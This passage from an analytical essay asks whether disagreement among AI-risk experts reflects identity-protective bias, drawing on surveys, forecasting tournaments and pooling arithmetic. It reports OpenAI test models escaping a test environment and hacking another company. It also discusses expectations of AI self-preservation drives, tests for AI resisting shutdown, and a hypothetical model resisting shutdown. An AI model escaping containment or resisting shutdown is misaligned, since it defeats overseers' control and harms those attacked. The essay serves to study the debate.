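| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been keener to take part.

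Beliefs can also cluster without dividing people into separate groups. 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve professional attention. A description of two opposed camps leaves out people who hold both.

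The beliefs within each cluster are also logically connected. Anyone who expects AI to remain a tool without goals has good reason to think that people can switch it off, and therefore to worry less. Group identity is a more plausible explanation when unrelated beliefs go together, as American views on guns and climate change do. Field asked whether some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, a belief less closely connected to the rest. It correlated little with the other beliefs, although the few safety researchers agreed with it more than other participants did.

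Preferences were also correlated with beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon tended to think humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4), while people who never wanted AGI tended to disagree (1.8). Believing in a reliable off switch is a sensible reason to want faster progress. But wanting faster progress could also make someone less critical of arguments that an off switch would work, and answers collected at one time can't show whether the belief or the preference came first.

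### Does ignorance explain low concern?

Field also asked experts how familiar they were with AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so more than 21% had at least heard the term.

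People who were less familiar with the term were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

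Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the ideas should make sceptics more concerned. But concern could just as plausibly come first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it and pick up the vocabulary as they read. Working among safety researchers could also teach people the vocabulary and make them more concerned. The correlation includes safety researchers, who know the terms from their work.

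In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave participants one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle, though only 87 people got this far in the survey and the readings took less than five minutes. A longer course might have had more effect.

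Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Of the participants, 51% thought that advanced AI systems would develop self-preservation drives, although most were unfamiliar with safety researchers' term for this. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning. A sceptic could argue from that result, with about as much justification, that concern about catastrophe comes from ignorance of how AI works.

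### Who works with whom?

Two studies have looked at whether safety researchers and ethics researchers form separate communities. In these studies, "safety" means work on problems such as loss of control and robustness, and "ethics" means work on fairness, accountability and social harm. Neither study covers supporters of fast development or sceptics as groups.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by the keywords of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields were also further apart than chance would predict. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

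Part of the 83% comes from the method. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their labels, so co-authors will tend to share a label whatever they think of the other field. Specialists in different subjects also seldom write together, even when they get on well. The share of these authors who counted as "mixed", 51%, is no better as a measure of how divided the researchers are, because an author with twenty safety keywords and one ethics keyword would count as mixed.

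In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They then checked 272 of the papers themselves. They classed 95.4% of the full set as disengaged and only 32 papers, under 1%, as openly confrontational. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Some of the confrontational ethics papers argued that talk of future threats obscures harm that AI is already causing.

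Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition more reliable may omit ethics simply because the subject didn't come up. The two fields also study many of the same problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how to prevent misuse, and what to do about weak governance. Separate co-authors, shared problems and little open hostility would be expected of neighbouring specialties, but they would also fit rival groups that mostly ignore each other in print and argue elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss disputes on social media and online forums.

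### Employers, funders and the price of dissent

Funding could tie a position to a community, since researchers may hesitate to question an idea their salary depends on. Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. But they didn't measure how many researchers depend on the movement's money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation, but they didn't measure it either.

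There is a little more evidence about employers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to think that the public worries too much about AI. Working for a company may change people's views, or people who are relaxed about AI may be happier to work there. On another question, 43% of researchers in industry and 47% of those in universities said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Many AI companies would find such a rule very expensive, so the researchers in industry didn't simply take their employers' side.

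The weakest evidence is on whether people are penalised for dissenting from their own camp. Field notes that online arguments have turned "tribal", with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist". But identity protection depends mainly on what a person's own side thinks, and insults from opponents may even raise someone's standing with allies. None of these surveys or studies of papers tracked whether safety researchers who publicly lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, or sceptics who raised theirs, lost collaborators, invitations or funding, which would be a better test.

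### What worries AI researchers most?

Most AI researchers may not belong to any camp. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answers varied widely. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

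The survey also asked researchers how, if at all, AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives", a question taken from a 2023 survey of people in the United Kingdom. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed more on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Among researchers, 9% said they do, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later.

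The 97% of researchers who did not name existential risk may still take it seriously, because the question asked for only one worry. Someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction might answer "misinformation" because it is happening now. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers instead asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

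The two results are compatible, but each is useful to a different camp. An organisation that focuses on existential risk ran the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues, who think such risks receive too much attention, designed the other. They criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other concerns. As with the immigration data that 71 teams analysed in different ways, the results depend heavily on choices researchers make beforehand. That doesn't show that either survey's designers were biased, but quoting only one of the two figures would be misleading.

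### Do the camps follow party politics?

AI regulation doesn't seem to divide the public along left–right lines the way climate change divides Americans. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

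People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, but similar on the left and right. People on the left were no keener on government rules than people on the right, contrary to Lundgren and Tallberg's prediction.

The survey is a limited test of party loyalty because its measure of ideology was based on three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and didn't include which party people supported. It also compared left and right across all seven countries combined, which could hide a divide in one of them. Still, it gives no sign that the public as a whole treats caution about AI as a left-wing or right-wing position.

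The campaign against superintelligence has also drawn support from across politics. The AI Safety Newsletter describes the signers of the 2025 letter, who include religious leaders and five Nobel laureates, as a bipartisan coalition. But experts could be loyal to groups that have nothing to do with political parties. A safety researcher and a sceptic might vote the same way and give the same answers on Kahan's worldview scales, yet still care a lot about what their own colleagues think of them.

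### Company staff who asked for a way to slow down

Many employees of leading AI companies are wary of fast development, which would be surprising if employers determined people's positions. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a letter warning that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. Willison quotes a later count of 1,324 signers.

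The signers had different concerns. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote about AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about whether the technology would serve the public interest. She has also studied how attempts to filter toxic language can disadvantage marginalised groups, a typical subject of research on present harms. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* describes a separate division in Silicon Valley over open models, which anyone can download and modify. A person's view on pacing doesn't determine their view on open models.

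The letter is good evidence that one can't infer someone's position from their employer. It is weaker evidence that people broke with their group, because it is cautiously worded and the signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls it "notably careful and slightly vague". Someone who favours fast development could sign it without contradiction, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but loses much less if everyone is limited. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation this way.

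Some signers may have feared consequences. A copy of the list from the day the letter appeared, posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. The list doesn't give their reasons, but they might have been worried about their managers, unwelcome publicity or the opinion of colleagues. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hardly went against their employers by signing, though, because both companies publicly supported the idea of pacing development.

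Changes of mind would be stronger evidence against fixed camps than signatures, because many signers may have held these views for years. Stephanie Chan, one of the signers, wrote that progress had repeatedly surprised her, however often she updated her predictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Altman may have been responding to the evidence, but he also had commercial and political reasons to sound cautious after the incident. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of what he privately believed before and after it.

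## Do AI risk experts' estimates show signs of identity protection?

The estimates show patterns that identity protection would produce, but each pattern has other plausible causes. The best evidence comes from forecasting studies that recorded people's probability estimates before and after they argued with the other side.

If experts are protecting an identity, they should change their estimates little after a debate, because a good argument from the other camp doesn't reduce the social risk of disagreeing with their own. They should look harder for flaws in evidence against their camp's view than in evidence for it. The gap between camps should also persist among the best-informed people, since knowing more doesn't change how colleagues react to a belief. The table compares these predictions with those of two other explanations.

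| What researchers might observe | Identity protection | Attachment to one's own theory | Different starting beliefs, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change after a debate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people hear little that is new |
| Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, because such evidence is usually surprising too |
| A gap among the best informed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the evidence is weak or ambiguous |
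| A change in how people weigh evidence when only their camp's stake in it changes | Yes | No | No |

Only the last observation would set identity protection apart, and the studies of AI experts so far bear on the other three.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They estimated the chance of disaster by 2100, read one another's reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

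Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

The lack of movement may partly reflect a poor debate. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom were anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, which resembles identity protection but is only one person's impression. A commenter also noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

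People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks, which loyalty to a camp in the AI debate doesn't explain very well. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain this pattern. So would belonging to a community that worries about all these dangers, such as effective altruism. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

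### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

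The study recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers could change their minds.

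| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because participants could summarise the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, although three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, not to anything they had heard from the sceptics.

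Each group pointed to how many steps the outcome it doubted would take. Sceptics thought extinction by 2100 unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong. One argument from the concerned participants was that survival would require many things to go right. Each group may have scrutinised an unwelcome conclusion more closely, or the two may have started from different assumptions about what happens by default.

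The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, while a no would reassure the concerned group. Based on participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

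Consistency partly requires the expected change to be this small, even though it looks stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Experts may also learn little about the rest of the century from seven years of news.

The actual narrowing could be smaller than forecast because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, people may interpret the same event differently. If a test found that an AI system had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might assume that it had met the definition only technically. Identity protection could explain these different interpretations, but so could ordinary differences in expectation.

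Another crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could matter to people because they want to stay in line with their group, or because they trust their peers' judgment and would take a change of mind as a sign of important news. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they didn't test it.

The sceptics made some concessions that they would have had reason to avoid if they were protecting the view that fears about AI are exaggerated. They put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%, and one of them wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". These concessions could still be consistent with identity protection if only the estimate for 2100 had come to signal which group someone belonged to.

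### How modest biases could produce a large gap

The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 208 when expressed as odds (0.25 and about 0.0012).

Modest biases could produce a gap of this size. Suppose everyone starts at 1.7% and reads five independent pieces of evidence, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1, so that nobody should change their estimate. Concerned readers multiply their odds by 1.7 for each piece, while sceptics divide theirs by 1.7. Each piece therefore widens the gap between the groups' odds by a factor of 1.7 × 1.7, or 2.89, and after five pieces the odds differ by a factor of 2.89⁵, or about 202. The concerned readers end at about 20% and the sceptics at about 0.12%.

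Unbiased people could also end up with this gap. If one group starts at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and both judge all the evidence correctly, their odds will still differ by a factor of 208 afterwards, because both groups multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratios. Starting odds that differ by a factor of 14, combined with biases that contribute another factor of about 14, would produce nearly the same gap. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether it came from bias, different starting odds, or both.

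A bias of 1.7 on each side is large compared with Thaler's experiment on political news, where welcome and unwelcome messages differed by very roughly a factor of 1.45. At that rate, producing the whole gap would take about 14 independent pieces of evidence, all misjudged in the same direction.

The factor of 208 also depends on who took part. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the factor doesn't measure how far apart AI experts in general are. In the 2022 tournament, the odds that AI specialists and superforecasters gave for extinction from AI differed by a factor of about 8. To produce that gap, it would be enough for each group to misjudge two pieces of evidence by a factor of 1.7, in opposite directions.

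### Which forecasters turned out to be right?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and in a mathematics competition for school students.

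| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives ratios between about 2 and 4. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. But all four outcomes depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

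Specialists in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the questions, but specialists made larger errors on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the specialists expected faster technical progress of every kind, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

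Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. If the people with the highest or lowest estimates had been poor judges of evidence in general, they should have been less accurate than others, but they weren't. This is only weak evidence against identity protection, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and a person can forecast the price of hydrogen impartially and still be biased about extinction risk. Many of the questions also required little judgment, since a rule that predicted no change did better than the typical participant.

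### What did experts say in 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters who answer new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's early surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The questions included whether AI would help solve one of mathematics' most famous open problems by 2040. No camp's reputation depends on the answer, so experts can disagree widely about AI without having rival identities.

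The panel can also show whether people change their minds. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, members predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology on a par with electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

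Superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than the experts, and they revised their estimates further when AI improved quickly. In the same survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. People would not behave this way if doubt about AI were part of their identity. But superforecasters are not a group defined by a side in the AI debate, and the scale measures how much AI will matter, whether for good or ill.

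The next survey, held a month later from 19 May to 10 June, asked about AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports members' estimates of the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Members also estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures.

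| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could therefore agree completely about how dangerous each future would be and still give estimates for 2100 that differ by a factor of up to five, if each was sure of a different future. That difference is substantial and involves no bias, but it is much smaller than a factor of 208.

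The survey closed a month before OpenAI's test models broke into the company Hugging Face in July. No survey of experts' estimates of catastrophe since the break-in seems to be available yet. The closest substitute is a dashboard of forecasts made by language models, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September, but it can't show how human specialists reacted to the attack. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the models' forecasts of the chance of AI killing about a billion people were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

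Statements by individuals don't show this either. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote after the attack that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Nobody can tell whether the attack changed his estimate without knowing what he privately believed in June.

### What else could explain the gap?

People may sort themselves into camps before they study the evidence. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers put the risk at 20%, the rest put it at 0.12%, and the first group is 20 times as likely to go into safety research. The first group would then make up 69% of safety researchers, and their field's median estimate would be 20%, even though nobody had changed their mind or misread anything. The specialists' links with effective altruism suggest that some such sorting took place in the 2022 tournament. Identity protection could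 still keep people in a camp after they join it.

Experts' estimates may also differ because they hold different beliefs about how AI works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points of disagreement on which the others depended. About 40% of these points were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values. Factual claims made up a larger share, 39%, of the arguments' overall content.

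Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Small differences over the causes of catastrophe can multiply into a large difference over its probability. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements between their groups: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. If catastrophe requires all four to go badly, two people can reach very different totals without giving an extreme answer on any one of them. Someone who gives each a 67% chance of going badly, assuming the earlier ones have, arrives at 20% overall, while someone who gives each 18.6% arrives at 0.12%.

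Koçak and colleagues studied what people argued in public and make no claim about why, so their result is compatible with identity protection. Motivated reasoners need a case that would convince others, and a claim about what future AI will do is easier to defend than a false statement about the present. However, the result counts against the idea that the two sides disagree only because they want different things.

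The groups also started from different comparisons, or reference classes. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration noted that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the choice between them can set a person's starting estimate before they consider any evidence about AI. People may still pick up their preferred comparison from colleagues.

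Part of the gap could come from how people express small probabilities. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An institute staff member thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less affected, but even a tiny fraction of that effect would be enough to matter here.

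### An audience at Harvard

If knowledge makes people harder to persuade, those who know a debate well should respond less to a talk about it than newcomers do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then presented him with counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

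Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Experts protecting their identities would change their estimates less, but so would experts who had heard the arguments before, as these probably had. The two who did change their estimates both lowered them, but this is very weak evidence. If each was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time by chance. The experts also rated their own knowledge, and only after the event.

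The rest of the audience was unusual too. Its average estimate was already far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, presumably because such a talk tends to attract people who are worried. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The event shows that one evening can change newcomers' estimates, at least temporarily, but it provides almost no evidence about experts.

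### A charge that fits either side

Anyone who doubts an estimate of AI risk can find a motive for it. Safety researchers might exaggerate the danger because it makes their work important and keeps their funders interested. Company researchers might play it down because regulation would cost their employers money, and academic sceptics might do so because they have spent years saying that the technology is overrated. Since this kind of accusation can be made against any estimate, it is not evidence that a particular one is wrong.

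Participants in the adversarial collaboration made such charges themselves. One sceptic complained that the concerned side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". That may be true, but the sceptic could also have asked how often superforecasters discuss AI with people who disagree with them.

In *Psychological elitism*, Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) make a general argument against diagnosing other people's hidden motives. They don't discuss AI, but Philip Tetlock also worked on the adversarial collaboration. They argue that psychologists who attribute a belief to unconscious motives should first show that their own reasoning is free of them. This is hard because researchers rarely have an independent way to establish why anyone believes something, and almost any explanation based on motives has an alternative based on ordinary thinking. They recommend "epistemic parity",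 which means starting with equal consideration for the person's own explanation and the psychologist's, then letting evidence favour one of them.

Parity is a sensible starting point for the AI debate, where the people who diagnose bias usually belong to a camp themselves. But Mitchell and Tetlock think political commitments probably play some part when experts belong to clashing schools, as they do when the public divides along party lines. That inference is too quick for disputes over AI, because people could form clashing schools without any such commitment if they used different reference classes.

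AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates don't come from any validated model or method, and so present vague intuitions with false precision. This criticism doesn't concern forecasters' motives, and the essay explicitly doesn't accuse them of trying to mislead anyone. If the criticism is right, bias is also harder to detect, because nobody knows what an unbiased estimate would be. The essay also objects to the attention that existential risk receives, so it comes from one side of the debate, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

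### An experiment that could test for it

No switched-result experiment on AI experts has turned up so far, though one may exist. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on AI systems that offers a useful model. Researchers measured the prior beliefs of four AI agents, then gave them the same data to analyse, labelled as being about COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol use or an unnamed "exposure X". The agents have few expectations about the unnamed exposure, so that version provides a baseline for the other two.

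An experiment on human specialists could meet the conditions for a valid test in four steps:

1. Specialists from several camps privately estimate the probability of a specific claim, for example that a certain AI model will resist being shut down in a completed but unpublished test. They also say which groups' respect matters to them.
2. They read the methods of an earlier study of the same model and say how probable each possible result would be if the claim were true, and if it were false. This commits them to a likelihood ratio before they know the result.
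3. They learn the result, which favours one camp for half of them and the other camp for the rest. Separately, half of them read that the usual remedy for such behaviour is a ban on training larger models, and half that it is a cheap repair that would let companies carry on.
4. They estimate the claim's probability again in private, and earn more if they are accurate.

The change of remedy matters most because it varies the stakes while holding the evidence constant, as Kahan's geoengineering experiment did. Suppose supporters of fast development start at 20%, commit to a likelihood ratio of 3 and see a result that supports the claim. Without bias, they should move to 43% whichever remedy is mentioned. If they reach 43% when the remedy is cheap but only about 31% when it is a ban, they are discounting the evidence by a factor of 1.7 because of its consequences. If the discount is also larger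 among people with closer ties to their camp, identity protection becomes the best explanation. A discount of the same size under both remedies would point to attachment to a theory or general caution about changing one's mind.

The experiment would need far more people than the 22 in the adversarial collaboration. If specialists' responses have a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the odds, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 1.7-fold difference in the odds would require about 125 people for each remedy in each camp, or 500 for two camps. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, so recruiting enough people would be difficult but may be possible. Asking each person about several claims would reduce the number needed.

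The result would show only how people read one new study, not how they read everything behind their current estimates. It would still limit how much bias could plausibly contribute to the gap. For example, if the discount were 1.1 on each side, it would take about 28 independent pieces of evidence, all misjudged in the same direction, to separate two groups by a factor of 208.

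## What can people who collect expert estimates do about it?

The organisers of an expert panel can't tell whether a member is protecting an identity, but they can limit the damage from bias by changing whom they ask, what those people read first and how they combine the answers.

The choice of members matters a great deal when camps are far apart. Take the medians at the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. One common way to combine probabilities is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean:

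pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Here o₁ is the first expert's odds, o₂ the second's, and so on for all n experts. For one concerned expert and one sceptic, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, and its square root gives combined odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. The table shows how the combined probability changes with the make-up of a panel of four.

| Panel | Geometric mean of odds | Simple average |
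|---|---|---|
| Two concerned, two sceptics | 1.7% | 10% |
| Three concerned, one sceptic | 6.2% | 15% |
| One concerned, three sceptics | 0.45% | 5% |

Swapping which group is in the majority changes the pooled estimate by a factor of about 14 and the simple average by a factor of three. An organiser can therefore determine the result by choosing who is on the panel, even if nobody on it is biased.

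How the estimates are combined also matters. Suppose the sceptic on an even panel says 0.0001%, the lowest final estimate in the AI risk collaboration. The simple average stays at 10%, because the sceptic's exact estimate barely affects it. The geometric mean falls to 0.05%, which gives one very confident person a lot of influence.

An even panel's 1.7% would be exactly right if everyone should have stayed at 1.7% and the two camps misjudged the evidence by equal factors in opposite directions, because their errors would cancel. If the camps began with different odds, or only one of them was biased, there is no particular reason to expect the midpoint to be correct.

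### Recruit from several camps and report them separately

The easiest remedy is to publish each camp's estimates next to the combined figure. This doesn't make any expert less biased, but a regulator who sees 20% and 0.12% will know that hardly anyone on the panel believes the combined figure of 1.7%.

Organisers should record which camp each expert belongs to before collecting estimates, for example by asking about their employers, their funders and whose respect they value. Sorting experts by their answers afterwards would guarantee a gap between the camps. Organisers should also fix the sorting rule in advance. In the dispute over immigration research, the apparent effect of politics depended on how the analysts sorted 71 teams into categories.

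A balanced panel is harder to define. Equal numbers from each camp would give a small camp as much influence as a large one, while matching the proportions in the field could leave some camps with no members on a panel of ten. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, makes a similar objection to balancing research fields politically, because somebody would have to decide how much imbalance is acceptable and then keep the field at that level. Celniker prefers methods that work regardless of the direction of the bias.

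### Judge the study before seeing its result

One such method is blinding, which Celniker tested in the four experiments later published as *Of preferences and priors*.

In one of them, 466 Americans read about a study of the death penalty. It compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where one state in each pair had the death penalty and the other didn't. Some participants rated the methods before seeing the result, answering questions such as whether ten pairs were enough. Others rated them after reading that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs.

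Among participants who knew the result, those who supported the death penalty rated the methods more highly. The standardised coefficient was 0.48, meaning that someone one standard deviation more supportive rated the methods about half a standard deviation higher. Among those who rated the methods without knowing the result, the coefficient was −0.03, which is close to zero. Most of the bias came from people marking down unwelcome evidence. Strong opponents of the death penalty rated the methods almost a point lower on a seven-point scale if they knew the result, while strong supporters' ratings hardly differed.

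A similar experiment used a study that found trigger warnings (notices that upcoming material may be distressing) don't reduce anxiety. Blinding again removed the link between people's opinions and their ratings, but the link was much weaker to begin with (−0.19).

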